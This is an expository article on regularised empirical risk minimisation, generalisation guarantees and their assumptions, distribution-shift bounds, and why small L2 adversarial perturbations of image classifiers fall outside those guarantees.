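# Regularised empirical risk minimisation and small L2 perturbations of its inputs

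## The training objective and its penalty term

In supervised learning, a computer builds a prediction rule from examples that already carry the right answer, such as photographs labelled with the object they show or patients' measurements paired with the later diagnosis. The usual method chooses the rule that minimises the average error on those examples plus a penalty for complexity. A rule chosen this way can be accurate on new examples and still misclassify inputs almost identical to ones it classifies correctly.

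*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) traces the first observation of such perturbations to *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013). One of the networks in the 2013 paper, a small one for reading handwritten digits, was trained with a complexity penalty and misread only 1.64% of test images. For each training image, Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change that would make the network misread it. These changes, typically about 0.06 per pixel on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, reduced its accuracy on those images from 100% to zero.

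### From risk to the regularised objective

An input $x$ is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in an image. Its label $y$ is the answer that goes with it, which is a class in classification and a quantity in regression. A model $f$ turns an input into a prediction $f(x)$, and training sets the model's adjustable numbers, called its weights $w$. The loss measures how wrong one prediction is. Regression commonly uses the squared loss $(y - f(x))^2$. For classification, the simplest choice is the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong class and 0 for a right one.

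Vapnik, in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, sets up the learning problem with inputs and labels that come independently from a fixed but unknown probability distribution $P$. The risk of a model is its expected loss over that distribution:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\,\text{loss}(f(x), y)\,]$$

Vapnik (1999) points out in *Overview of Statistical Learning Theory* that, with the 0–1 loss, the risk is the probability of a classification error. We would like to minimise the risk, but we can't compute it because we don't know $P$. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) instead chooses the model with the lowest empirical risk, which is the average loss on a training set of $n$ examples. Least squares and maximum likelihood, two much older methods, are special cases of ERM.

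The stand-in can mislead. A polynomial with as many coefficients as there are data points passes through every point exactly, noise included, and may predict badly everywhere in between. This is overfitting, and the standard remedy is to add a term that grows with the model's complexity. Regularised ERM chooses the model that minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{loss}(f(x_i), y_i) \;+\; \lambda\,\Omega(f)$$

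The sum runs over the training examples $(x_i, y_i)$, and the first term is the empirical risk. The regulariser, or penalty, $\Omega(f)$ is a single number that measures how complex the model is. The strength $\lambda \ge 0$ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the empirical risk. At $\lambda = 0$ the method is plain ERM, and as $\lambda$ grows the data matter less, until they hardly affect the result. Practitioners usually try several values of $\lambda$ and keep the one whose fitted model predicts best on held-out examples.

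The most common penalty is the squared L2 norm of the weights. The L2 norm of a vector is its Euclidean length, $\|w\|_2 = \sqrt{w_1^2 + \dots + w_p^2}$, so the penalty is the sum of the squared weights. In a linear model $f(x) = w\cdot x + b$, the penalty normally excludes the intercept $b$.

### Four common instances

Ridge regression combines a linear model with the squared loss and the squared L2 penalty:

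$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (y_i - w\cdot x_i)^2 + \lambda \|w\|_2^2$$

For a linear model, the weights that minimise the mean squared error plus $\lambda\|w\|^2$ have an exact formula, $w = (X^\top X + kI)^{-1}X^\top Y$, where the rows of the matrix $X$ are the $n$ inputs, $Y$ is the column of labels and $k = n\lambda$. Hoerl and Kennard (1970) proposed this formula in *Ridge Regression* for data whose input variables are strongly correlated, which makes some eigenvalues $d_j$ of $X^\top X$ close to zero. The expected squared distance between the least-squares weights and the true ones is $\sigma^2 \sum_j 1/d_j$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in the labels, so one tiny eigenvalue is enough to make the estimates very inaccurate. Adding $k$ to every eigenvalue before inverting the matrix prevents this.

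The lasso, which Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, introduced, keeps the squared loss but penalises the sum of absolute values:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (y_i - w\cdot x_i)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|$$

When the input variables are uncorrelated and on a common scale, ridge regression multiplies every least-squares weight by the same factor below 1, while the lasso subtracts a fixed amount from each weight's size and stops at zero. Many lasso weights therefore end up exactly zero, which makes the model easier to interpret. Tibshirani illustrates the difference with two weights. The models that satisfy a limit on $|w_1| + |w_2|$ form a square standing on its corner, and the best fit among them is often at a corner, where one weight is zero. A limit on $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ gives a disc, which has no corners.

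For two classes labelled $-1$ and $+1$, penalised logistic regression uses a loss that comes from a probability. The model assigns the correct label the probability $1/(1 + e^{-y(w\cdot x + b)})$, and the loss is minus the logarithm of it:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \log\!\left(1 + e^{-y_i(w\cdot x_i + b)}\right) + \lambda\|w\|_2^2$$

If a flat boundary separates the training classes perfectly, multiplying $w$ and $b$ by any factor above 1 lowers the loss, so without a penalty no finite $w$ minimises it.

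A larger $\lambda$ doesn't always improve accuracy. Szegedy and colleagues trained the ten-class version of this model on handwritten digits at three strengths (their penalty carries a slightly different constant). Test error was 7.4% at $\lambda = 0.0001$, 9.4% at 0.01 and 20% at 1. Training error also rose, from 6.7% to 10% to 21.2%. With the weakest penalty, test error was less than one percentage point above training error, so there was very little overfitting for a stronger penalty to reduce.

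The support vector machine began as a geometric idea. Among all flat boundaries that separate two classes, take the one with the widest empty strip, or margin, around it. If every training example satisfies $y_i(w\cdot x_i + b) \ge 1$, the strip is $2/\|w\|_2$ wide, so the widest margin belongs to the smallest weights. Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, extended the method to classes that overlap by letting examples violate the condition at a price, with a constant $C$ that sets the price. In the form now standard, this is regularised ERM with the hinge loss:

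$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \max\bigl(0,\; 1 - y_i(w\cdot x_i + b)\bigr) + \lambda\|w\|_2^2$$

The two constants are related by $C = 1/(2n\lambda)$, so a high price on violations is the same thing as a weak penalty.

### What the penalty does to a fit

A model with one weight shows the effect in numbers. Take four training examples with inputs $-2, -1, 1, 2$ and labels $-3, -3, 1, 5$, and fit $f(x) = wx$. The empirical risk works out to $1 + 2.5(w-2)^2$, so least squares gives $w = 2$. Adding $\lambda w^2$ moves the minimum to

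$$w = \frac{5}{2.5 + \lambda}$$

At $\lambda = 0.5$ the weight is 1.67, and at $\lambda = 2.5$ it is 1. The fit to the training data necessarily gets worse each time. Ridge regression never reduces the weight to zero, however large $\lambda$ is. The lasso would give $w = 2 - \lambda/5$ for $\lambda$ up to 10, and $w = 0$ for any larger $\lambda$.

One justification for accepting a worse fit treats the penalty as a limit on the class of models. The ridge solution at $\lambda = 2.5$ is the same as the one found by minimising the empirical risk over weights between $-1$ and $1$. More generally, Vapnik arranges models in nested sets according to the largest $\|w\|$ allowed, and shows that for a convex loss, minimising the empirical risk within one set is equivalent to minimising the empirical risk plus a suitable multiple of $\|w\|^2$. A smaller set contains fewer models that can fit noise. Generalisation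 bounds address how far this limits the gap between empirical risk and risk.

The penalty also has a Bayesian reading, which Hoerl and Kennard mention. Suppose that before seeing any data one believes each weight to be normally distributed around zero with variance $\tau^2$, and that the labels carry normal noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The most probable weights given the data are then the ridge weights with

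$$\lambda = \frac{\sigma^2}{n\tau^2}$$

A strong penalty corresponds to a firm prior belief that the weights are small. For a fixed prior, the matching $\lambda$ shrinks as the number of training examples grows. If the noise variance in the example is 3, then $\lambda = 0.5$ corresponds to a prior standard deviation of about 1.2 for the slope, and $\lambda = 2.5$ to one of about 0.55.

Statisticians more often describe the penalty as a trade of bias for variance. Imagine drawing fresh labels for the same four inputs many times, from a true slope of 1.5 with noise variance 3, and refitting each time. Variance measures how much the fitted slope jumps around between draws, and bias is how far its average lies from 1.5. The expected squared error of the slope is the variance plus the squared bias:

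| $\lambda$ | Fitted $w$ on the data above | Empirical risk | Variance | Squared bias | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 1.28 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.27 |
| 2.5 | 1.00 | 3.50 | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.64 |

The mild penalty beats least squares and the heavy one does much worse. Hoerl and Kennard proved that some $k > 0$ always gives a smaller expected squared error than $k = 0$ in the linear regression problems they consider. This is because the variance falls immediately as $k$ rises from zero, while the squared bias starts out flat. The theorem assumes that the linear model is true, and it doesn't specify which $k$ to use. As Columbia Public Health's *Ridge Regression* notes, the ideal value depends on the unknown weights, so one has to estimate it from the data.

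### Weight decay in neural networks

Neural networks have no closed-form solution, so training proceeds in small steps. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes the gradient of the loss on a small batch of examples and moves the weights a short distance downhill, at a learning rate $\alpha$. If the objective includes $\lambda\|w\|_2^2$, the penalty contributes $2\lambda w$ to the gradient, and each step becomes

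$$w \leftarrow (1 - 2\alpha\lambda)\,w - \alpha\,\nabla \text{loss}$$

With an L2 penalty, each step of plain gradient descent multiplies the weights by a number slightly below 1, then subtracts the scaled gradient of the data loss. This shrinkage is called weight decay, and people use "weight decay" and "L2 penalty" as synonyms because the two are equivalent under plain gradient descent.

An L2 penalty and weight decay are not equivalent for most large networks today, because these are usually trained with adaptive optimisers such as Adam. Adam divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients, and if the penalty is part of the objective, its gradient is divided too. Suppose two weights are equal in size, but one has typical gradients around 10 and the other around 0.1. Plain SGD gives the penalty the same pull toward zero on both, while Adam makes the pull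 on the first about a hundred times weaker than on the second. In *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) proved that when an optimiser scales the gradients of different weights by different amounts, no L2 coefficient reproduces true weight decay.

AdamW removes weight shrinkage from the gradient and applies it directly to the weights, at the same rate for all of them. On the image datasets CIFAR-10 and a reduced ImageNet, it lowered test error by about 15% relative to Adam with an L2 penalty. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) further limits the equivalence between an L2 penalty and weight decay to unmodified SGD, which excludes even SGD with momentum (a version that averages over past steps).

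AdamW doesn't strictly minimise empirical risk plus $\lambda\|w\|_2^2$. Loshchilov and Hutter show that if Adam's rescaling of the gradients stayed fixed throughout training, AdamW's steps would match a penalty that weights each $w_j^2$ by the typical gradient size for that weight. In practice the rescaling changes at every step, so this is only a rough guide. The constants aren't comparable across methods either. AdamW multiplies its decay setting by the learning rate, so the 0.1 that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives as typical for large language models is milder than it sounds next to the ridge example. At a learning rate of 0.0003, it shrinks the weights by only 0.003% per step.

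### Where the objective came from

The penalty and the theory of empirical risk have separate origins. In 1963 the Soviet mathematician Andrey Tikhonov published a four-page note, *On the solution of ill-posed problems and the method of regularization*, on problems whose solution may not be unique or may change greatly when the data change slightly. In the United States, Arthur Hoerl had suggested the ridge formula in 1962 to control unstable least-squares estimates, and he and Robert Kennard of the chemical company DuPont worked out its properties in a 1970 paper. According to course notes from Queen's University, Hoerl worked independently of Tikhonov.

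Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis instead asked when average loss on a sample converges to expected loss for a whole class of models at once. In *The Nature of Statistical Learning Theory*, Vapnik (1999) lists both their result and the regularisation work of Tikhonov, Ivanov and Phillips among the 1960s discoveries that made the modern theory possible. In an earlier paper on risk minimisation, he combined the two strands and identified the penalised objective with the weight decay that neural-network researchers were already using. He also reported that a network for reading US postal codes had an error rate of 5.1% under plain ERM and 4.1% when the same architecture was trained with a method that included a form of weight decay.

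### Weights and inputs

Hoerl and Kennard wanted weights that change little when the data used for fitting change slightly. An adversarial perturbation instead adds a small vector $\delta$ to an input after fitting, when the weights are fixed. The penalty depends only on the weights $w$. For a linear model, the penalty and the perturbation are connected only through the product $w \cdot \delta$, the amount by which the perturbation changes the score. Smaller weights make that product smaller, but they also shrink the score $w \cdot x$ that the perturbation has to overcome.

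There is also reason to doubt that overfitting, which the penalty is meant to correct, makes these perturbations work. Szegedy and colleagues found that networks trained on separate examples also misclassified a sizeable share of the altered images, which one wouldn't expect if each network had merely memorised quirks of its own training set. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed the effect to the largely linear way in which neural networks respond to their inputs. Whatever the cause, the objective measures the loss only at the training inputs $x_i$, not at the perturbed inputs $x_i + \delta$.

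## What the generalisation guarantee promises and what it assumes

A generalisation guarantee is a theorem that bounds the gap between the empirical risk and the risk. It explains why a low average loss on the training inputs can tell us something about the loss on inputs the model was not trained on. The proof of the simplest version needs only two inequalities and shows where each assumption is used.

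### One model, then a million

Take a single model $f$ that someone fixed before looking at the data. Write $Z_i$ for its loss on the $i$-th example, and suppose that losses lie between 0 and 1. The empirical risk $\hat R(f)$ is then the average of $n$ independent numbers, each with expected value $R(f)$. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that this average is too low by $t$ or more:

$$\Pr\bigl(R(f) - \hat R(f) \ge t\bigr) \le e^{-2nt^2}$$

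The proof, which Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, gives in full, starts from Markov's inequality: a non-negative random quantity exceeds a level $a$ with probability at most its expected value divided by $a$. Apply this to $e^{s\sum_i (R(f) - Z_i)}$ for some $s > 0$. The probability of a gap of $t$ or more is at most

$$e^{-snt}\; \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\prod_i e^{s(R(f)-Z_i)}\Bigr]$$

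Because the examples are independent, the expected value of the product equals the product of the expected values. Each factor is at most $e^{s^2/8}$, because the losses lie in an interval of length 1. The whole expression is therefore at most $e^{ns^2/8 - snt}$, which is smallest at $s = 4t$, where it equals $e^{-2nt^2}$.

Setting the right-hand side to a small failure probability $\delta$ and solving for $t$ gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

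$$R(f) \le \hat R(f) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For $n = 10{,}000$ and 95% confidence ($\delta = 0.05$), the gap is 1.2 percentage points. This guarantee applies to a held-out test set because nobody used the test examples to choose the model.

The guarantee doesn't apply to the training set, because the model is chosen using that data. Seldin compares this to choosing an archer for a competition by letting each candidate shoot once. If enough poor archers try, one will probably hit the bullseye by luck and be chosen. ERM likewise tends to select models whose empirical risk happens to be lower than their true risk.

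The union bound deals with this. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so for a class of $M$ models the probability that any of them has a gap of $t$ or more is at most $Me^{-2nt^2}$. Setting this to $\delta$ gives, for all $M$ models at once,

$$R(f) \le \hat R(f) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(M/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The inequality holds for every model in the class, so it holds for whichever one training returns, with or without a penalty. For one million models, 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, $\ln(M/\delta)$ is 16.8. Dividing by 20,000 and taking the square root gives 0.029, a gap of about 3 percentage points. A model with 2% training error would have a risk of at most about 5%. Increasing the number of models to a trillion widens the gap only to 3.9 points. A hundred times more data would cut the original gap to 0.3 points.

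*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a finite class isn't a realistic description of a neural network with real-valued weights, though it captures the main statistical mechanism. Computers store weights in finitely many bits, so every network does belong to a finite class, but that class is usually too large for the guarantee to be useful. With 32 bits per weight, a network with $p$ weights has up to $2^{32p}$ settings, and $\ln M$ is about $22p$. At 10,000 examples, the bound on the gap passes 100 percentage points at around 900 weights, so counting models is too crude for larger networks.

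### What the penalty buys

The failure probability $\delta$ need not be split evenly among the models. In a refinement that Seldin calls the Occam's razor bound, each model gets a share $\pi(f)$ of it, fixed before anyone sees the data, and the shares add up to at most 1. The gap for model $f$ becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln\bigl(1/(\pi(f)\,\delta)\bigr)}{2n}}$$

If simple models get large shares, choosing the model with the best guarantee means minimising the empirical risk plus a term that grows with complexity. This has the same form as regularised ERM, but the penalty comes from the theorem and is not the squared norm of the weights.

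For linear models with real-valued weights, theorists replace the count $M$ with a measure of how well the class can fit noise. Toss a fair coin for each training input to get a sign $\sigma_i = \pm 1$, and see how closely the best function in the class $F$ follows the coins. The Rademacher complexity is the expected result over coins and training inputs:

$$\text{Rad}(F) = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sup_{f \in F} \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \sigma_i f(x_i)\Bigr]$$

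If losses lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every model in the class satisfies

$$R(f) \le \hat R(f) + 2\,\text{Rad}(\text{loss} \circ F) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $\text{loss} \circ F$ means that the losses, and not the raw scores, have to follow the coins. The proof in *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) has three parts. First, replacing one training example changes the largest gap in the class by at most $1/n$, so this largest gap stays close to its expected value. Next, one compares the training set with an imaginary second sample from the same distribution. Swapping an example with its counterpart doesn't alter the expected value, which is what lets the random signs in. The two samples then contribute identical terms, hence the factor 2.

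The complexity of norm-bounded linear models is easy to work out. Suppose $\|w\|_2 \le B$ and every input has length at most $r$, and leave out the intercept. The weights that follow the coins best point along $\sum_i \sigma_i x_i$, so the supremum equals $\frac{B}{n}\|\sum_i \sigma_i x_i\|_2$. In the expected squared length of that sum, the cross terms $\sigma_i\sigma_j\, x_i \cdot x_j$ average to zero, and what remains is at most $nr^2$. Therefore

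$$\text{Rad} \le \frac{Br}{\sqrt n}$$

*Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (2025) gives a computer-checked version of this argument. *On the Rademacher Complexity of Linear Hypothesis Sets* (2020) proves lower bounds that match the upper bounds up to constants, which leaves little room to tighten the argument. In *On the Complexity of Linear Prediction*, Kakade, Sridharan and Tewari derive risk bounds from Rademacher complexities under either L1 or L2 limits on the weights.

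To get a statement about misclassification, use the hinge loss cut off at 1. It equals 1 on every misclassified input, and it changes by at most 1 when the score changes by 1, so passing from scores to losses doesn't increase the complexity. The probability of an error on a new input is then at most

$$\text{average clipped hinge loss} + \frac{2Br}{\sqrt n} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The norm-based bound does not depend on the number of input variables. An older bound, by Vapnik and Chervonenkis, depends on the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For flat boundaries, that number is one more than the number of variables. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) gives a form of the older bound whose gap exceeds 100 percentage points for 10,000 images of 784 pixels each. With $B = r = 1$, the norm-based gap is 3.2 points.

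The penalty limits the norm of $w$, and for the support vector machine without an intercept we can calculate the limit $B$ from $\lambda$. At $w = 0$ the hinge loss is 1 on every example and the penalty is zero, so the minimum of the objective is at most 1. The minimiser therefore satisfies $\lambda\|w\|_2^2 \le 1$, and we can take $B = 1/\sqrt\lambda$. For 10,000 examples with $r = 1$, the middle term of the bound is 2 points at $\lambda = 1$ and 20 points at $\lambda = 0.01$. At $\lambda = 0.0001$ it is 200 points, which makes the bound worthless.

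A large $\lambda$ can increase the first term because it favours small weights. The clipped hinge loss is zero only for inputs on the correct side of the boundary at a distance of at least $1/\|w\|_2$, and this distance grows as the weights shrink. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) identifies the ratio of norm to margin as the quantity that matters, since rescaling the weights alone could otherwise produce any margin.

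The penalty also leads to a guarantee by a second route, uniform stability. A training method is uniformly stable if deleting one training example changes the loss on any input by at most a small $\beta$. For convex losses with bounded slope, the squared L2 penalty makes $\beta$ of order $1/(\lambda n)$, and the survey bounds the risk in terms of $\beta$. The perturbation here is to the training set, not to the input, although people sometimes describe this stability as robustness to small perturbations.

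### The premises

Laid out as an argument, the guarantee has five premises.

1. The training examples are independent draws from $P$. Without independence the proof fails at the step that splits the product, and the result can fail too. Toss one fair coin and copy the outcome 10,000 times: the average is always exactly one half away from its expected value. Less extremely, 10,000 frames from ten videos may tell us little more than ten photographs would.

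2. New inputs are fresh draws from the same $P$. The risk $R(f)$ is an expected value under $P$, so the theorem has no content for inputs that come from elsewhere. Seldin's example is a language model that someone trains on *The Wall Street Journal* and then applies to Twitter, where its accuracy may change dramatically even though both are in English.

3. The loss is bounded. Suppose a model has loss zero except on one input in a million, where the loss is a million. Its risk is 1, but 99% of training sets with 10,000 examples would miss the bad input and show an empirical risk of 0. The 0–1 loss is safe from this and the squared loss isn't, unless something else limits it. A finite variance can stand in for a bound, through Chebyshev's inequality, but then the failure probability shrinks only like $1/n$ instead of exponentially.

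4. The class of models is limited. Imagine predicting from a student's ID number whether their birthday falls on an even day, with $n$ random draws from $2n$ students and a class that contains every possible assignment. Some model fits the sample perfectly. It can only guess for the students it hasn't seen, who are at least half of the total, so Seldin puts its expected error at one quarter or more.

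5. The quantity of interest is an average. A risk of 2% is compatible with an error on one input in fifty at random, and equally with an error on every member of a group that makes up 2% of the population. If we care about the worst case, or about a particular input, the average can be as small as we like without settling the matter.

These premises imply that, for all but a fraction $\delta$ of possible training sets, the risk of the chosen model is at most its empirical risk plus the gap. Regularisation affects the fourth premise but cannot make the second or fifth true.

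### Inputs chosen after the model

In most research on adversarial examples, the attacker violates the premise that test inputs come from $P$. Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, describes such an attack as sampling from a new distribution $p_{\text{adv}}$, by drawing an input from the ordinary distribution and modifying it slightly to make the model's loss as large as possible. The model then has to generalise to a distribution it was not trained on.

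Unlike the distribution of Twitter posts, $p_{\text{adv}}$ depends on $f$, because the attacker chooses inputs to suit the model's errors. Retraining the model therefore changes $p_{\text{adv}}$. The union bound dealt with a similar problem, in which the model depended on the data, by making the gap small for all models simultaneously. Since the input now depends on the model, the corresponding remedy would be to make the loss small at every point within the perturbation budget simultaneously. A small expected loss under $P$ does not require this, although one can treat the worst loss within the budget as a loss in its own right and prove bounds for that.

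Hoeffding's inequality can still bound a fixed model's expected error under a fixed attack procedure. If each of 10,000 fresh test inputs is attacked separately, the outcomes are independent, so with 95% confidence the expected error is at most 1.2 percentage points above the measured error. This bound covers only the attack used, and a better attack might find errors that this one missed.

Even this measurement is an average, as Goodfellow points out, because the starting inputs are random and only the modification is worst-case. An attacker who can choose the starting point doesn't need to perturb anything. If a classifier has a 2% error rate, the attacker can submit ordinary test images until one is misclassified, which takes 50 attempts on average, and then keep resubmitting that image. Over 10,000 attempts, the error rate is about 99.5%. To keep the error rate under this attack at 5%,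 the classifier would need an ordinary error rate of roughly one in 10,000.

How much this matters depends on the setting. Goodfellow imagines an intruder who wears patterned glasses to fool a face-recognition system at a guarded entrance. If every failed attempt risks arrest, the share of people such glasses could disguise is a useful measure of security. It is much less useful if the intruder can buy a copy of the system and practise at home.

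### When the test distribution changes

Some of the guarantee survives a change of distribution. Suppose that new inputs and labels come from $Q$ instead of $P$. The total variation distance between the two is the largest difference in the probability that they give to any set of outcomes:

$$\text{TV}(P,Q) = \sup_A |P(A) - Q(A)|$$

For any loss between 0 and 1,

$$R_Q(f) \le R_P(f) + \text{TV}(P,Q)$$

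This holds because the risk is the probability that the loss exceeds $u$, integrated over $u$ from 0 to 1. For each $u$, that probability differs between $P$ and $Q$ by at most the total variation distance, so the integral does too. The bound requires no assumption about the model, and $Q$ may even depend on $f$.

The result is useful for some changes. If 5% of the inputs come from an unknown source and the rest still come from $P$, the total variation distance is at most 0.05, so a model with 2% risk before the change has at most 7% after it.

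Small perturbations are a much harder case. Let $P$ put equal probability on each image in a finite data set of 784-pixel images with 256 grey levels, and let $Q$ be the same data set with every image uniformly brightened by a perturbation of L2 length 0.1. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, ignoring the limit at pure white, each pixel changes by 0.0036, slightly less than one grey level. No brightened image matches an original, because its pixel values fall between the grey levels. The set of brightened images therefore has probability 1 under $Q$ and 0 under $P$, so the total variation distance is 1, and the bound guarantees only that the new risk is at most the old risk plus 100 percentage points.

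A small shift of every point in a finite data set can give a total variation distance of 1, but the distance can be much smaller for a smooth distribution. If the data follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 in the direction of the shift, moving everything by 0.1 gives a total variation distance of 0.04. With a standard deviation of 0.01 in that direction, the distance is practically 1. *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (2021), a survey of learning across distributions, also objects that total variation tends to be very large, which makes the bound loose.

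But even with a smoother distribution, the bound can't offer reassurance about a successful attack, although it remains correct. Rearranging the inequality shows that the total variation distance is at least $R_Q(f) - R_P(f)$, so an attack that raises the error rate from 1% to 90% must produce a distance of at least 0.89. The accuracy of Szegedy and colleagues' small digit-reading network on the training images fell from 100% to zero, so the distance between the original and perturbed images must have been 1.

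### Measuring how far the inputs moved

Total variation takes no account of how far apart two inputs are. It gives the same answer for a shift of 0.1 as for replacing every image with random noise. Transport distance, also called Wasserstein distance, does take account of it. Think of $P$ as a heap of earth that one has to rearrange into the shape of $Q$, where moving a shovelful costs its mass times the distance. The transport distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

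$$W_1(P,Q) = \inf \; \mathbb{E}\,\|x - x'\|_2$$

The infimum runs over all ways of pairing inputs $x$ from $P$ with inputs $x'$ from $Q$. For the brightened images, pairing each image with its own brightened copy gives an average distance of 0.1. No pairing gives a smaller average, because the mean of the data has moved by 0.1. If the distance between any two different inputs counts as 1, the transport distance becomes the total variation distance (*Information-Theoretic Analysis of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, 2022).

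In return, the bound needs an assumption about the model. Suppose the loss changes by at most $L$ for each unit of distance that the input moves, and labels stay the same when inputs move. Then each pair in the plan adds at most $L\|x - x'\|_2$ to the loss, and

$$R_Q(f) \le R_P(f) + L\, W_1(P,Q)$$

The following table compares the two bounds on a finite data set, for a loss between 0 and 1 with $L = 0.5$.

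| Change to the data set | Total variation | Transport distance | Largest rise in risk, by total variation | Largest rise in risk, by transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every input shifted by 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | no information | 0.05 |
| Every input shifted by 10 | 1 | 10 | no information | no information |
| 5% of inputs moved by 10, the rest unchanged | 0.05 | at most 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

Transport distance does better on the small shift and worse when a few inputs move a long way. Limiting it also allows a somewhat different attacker than limiting how far each input can move. If every input moves by at most $\varepsilon$, the transport distance is at most $\varepsilon$, but a transport distance of 0.1 also allows 1% of the inputs to move by 10.

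The guarantee tells us little when $L$ is large. At $L = 10$, a shift of 0.1 adds 1 to the bound, which is the whole range of the loss. The 0–1 loss has no finite $L$ because it jumps from 0 to 1 at the decision boundary, so one has to work with a smoother loss that lies above it. For the hinge loss of a linear model, $L$ is the norm of the weights, and training against every distribution within a given transport distance leads in some cases to a penalty on that norm. For a neural network, $L$ may be very large, and ordinary training does not directly measure or limit it.

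Another theorem in the survey on domain adaptation makes a similar assumption about nearby points. It divides the space of inputs and labels into cells and assumes that a training example and a new example in the same cell have nearly equal losses. The bound on the gap then includes a term proportional to $\sqrt{K/n}$, where $K$ is the number of cells. Dividing the brightness range of each of 784 pixels into ten parts produces $10^{784}$ cells for every label, so no training set could be large enough to make the bound informative for images at this resolution.

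### From one domain to another

Domain adaptation is the field that deals most directly with changed distributions. It asks when a model trained on one source of data will work on another. In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) use the example of a spam filter trained on one group's email that has to serve a new user. Their first bound adds a total variation term to the source error, with the distance defined as twice the one above. They find this distance unsatisfactory because nobody can estimate it accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions, and because it considers every possible set of inputs, including sets on which no model in the class would go wrong.

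Their second bound replaces it with a distance that depends on the class $H$ of models. For a source distribution $S$ and a target distribution $T$,

$$R_T(f) \le R_S(f) + D_H(S,T) + e^*$$

Here $D_H$ is the largest difference, over all pairs of models in the class, between how often the two models disagree under $S$ and how often they disagree under $T$. (In the paper's notation, this is half of the $H\Delta H$-divergence.) The last term, $e^*$, is the smallest sum of source and target error that any single model in the class achieves.

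The proof compares $f$ with that best joint model, $h^*$. On the target, the error rate of $f$ is at most the error rate of $h^*$ plus the rate at which the two disagree. Their disagreement rate on the target exceeds their disagreement rate on the source by at most $D_H$. On the source, they disagree only when at least one of them errs, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their error rates. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

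Estimating $D_H$ requires only unlabelled inputs from both domains. This helps with the spam filter, because new email is plentiful but labelling it takes work. It can still be difficult in practice, because it involves a search over all pairs of models, as *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) notes. Estimation also takes a lot of data. For linear classifiers on 784-pixel images, with 10,000 unlabelled images from each domain, the allowance for sampling error in Ben-David and colleagues' theorem is about 5, even though an error rate can't exceed 1.

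Against an attacker, the bound has a more basic weakness, which the total variation bound shares. If an attack raises the error of $f$ from 1% to 90%, then $D_H + e^*$ is at least 0.89. When no model in the class does well on both ordinary and perturbed inputs, $e^*$ is large. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) warns that a classifier trained on the source then can't be approximately correct on the target. If such a model does exist, it agrees with $f$ on most ordinary inputs and disagrees on most perturbed ones, which makes $D_H$ large.

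*Theoretical Guarantees for Domain Adaptation with Hierarchical Optimal Transport* (2022) traces the transport-based versions of the guarantee to a 2017 paper by Redko and colleagues, and credits transport distance with capturing the geometry of the data. These versions again require a slowly varying loss, however, and they keep a joint error term.

The theory also addresses a different problem, in which the target distribution is fixed and its labels are scarce. Here, the distribution of perturbed inputs isn't fixed until training has finished. After that, each perturbed image keeps the label of the original, provided that the change is too small to alter what the image shows, so we can run the attack and count the errors.

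### Small errors on average, close to most inputs

A model can satisfy the guarantee and still have an error close to almost every input. Suppose inputs are spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, and a model errs only on strips of width 0.00001, placed every 0.01. Its risk is 0.1%, so a test set of 10,000 inputs would contain about ten errors. Yet every input lies within about 0.005 of a strip.

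With many input variables, the errors can lie in a single simple region, rather than in strips like these, and still be close to typical inputs. Suppose 784 input variables follow independent standard normal distributions, and a model errs exactly when the first variable exceeds 2.33. Its risk is 1%. Two random inputs typically lie about 40 apart, but half of all inputs lie within 2.33 of an error, since changing the first variable is enough to reach one. By a result called Gaussian isoperimetry, no other arrangement of the same 1% of errors would put them farther from the typical input.

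## Small perturbations measured by L2 distance

How much errors near typical inputs matter depends on how far an attacker can move an input. Researchers limit this distance with a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, the largest L2 length a change may have. The allowed changes are all vectors $\delta$ with $\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon$, so the changed inputs $x + \delta$ fill a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around $x$. An adversarial example is a point in this ball where the model's prediction is wrong.

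Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs for which the model predicts the right class everywhere in the ball. The ball includes $x$ itself, so robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, the share of unmodified test inputs that the model classifies correctly. The matching expected value over the distribution $P$ is the robust risk:

$$R_\varepsilon(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Bigl[\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon} \text{loss}(f(x+\delta), y)\Bigr]$$

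With the 0–1 loss, this is the probability that the classifier mislabels at least one point in the ball around a new input. As before, this assumes that the perturbations are too small to change the correct label.

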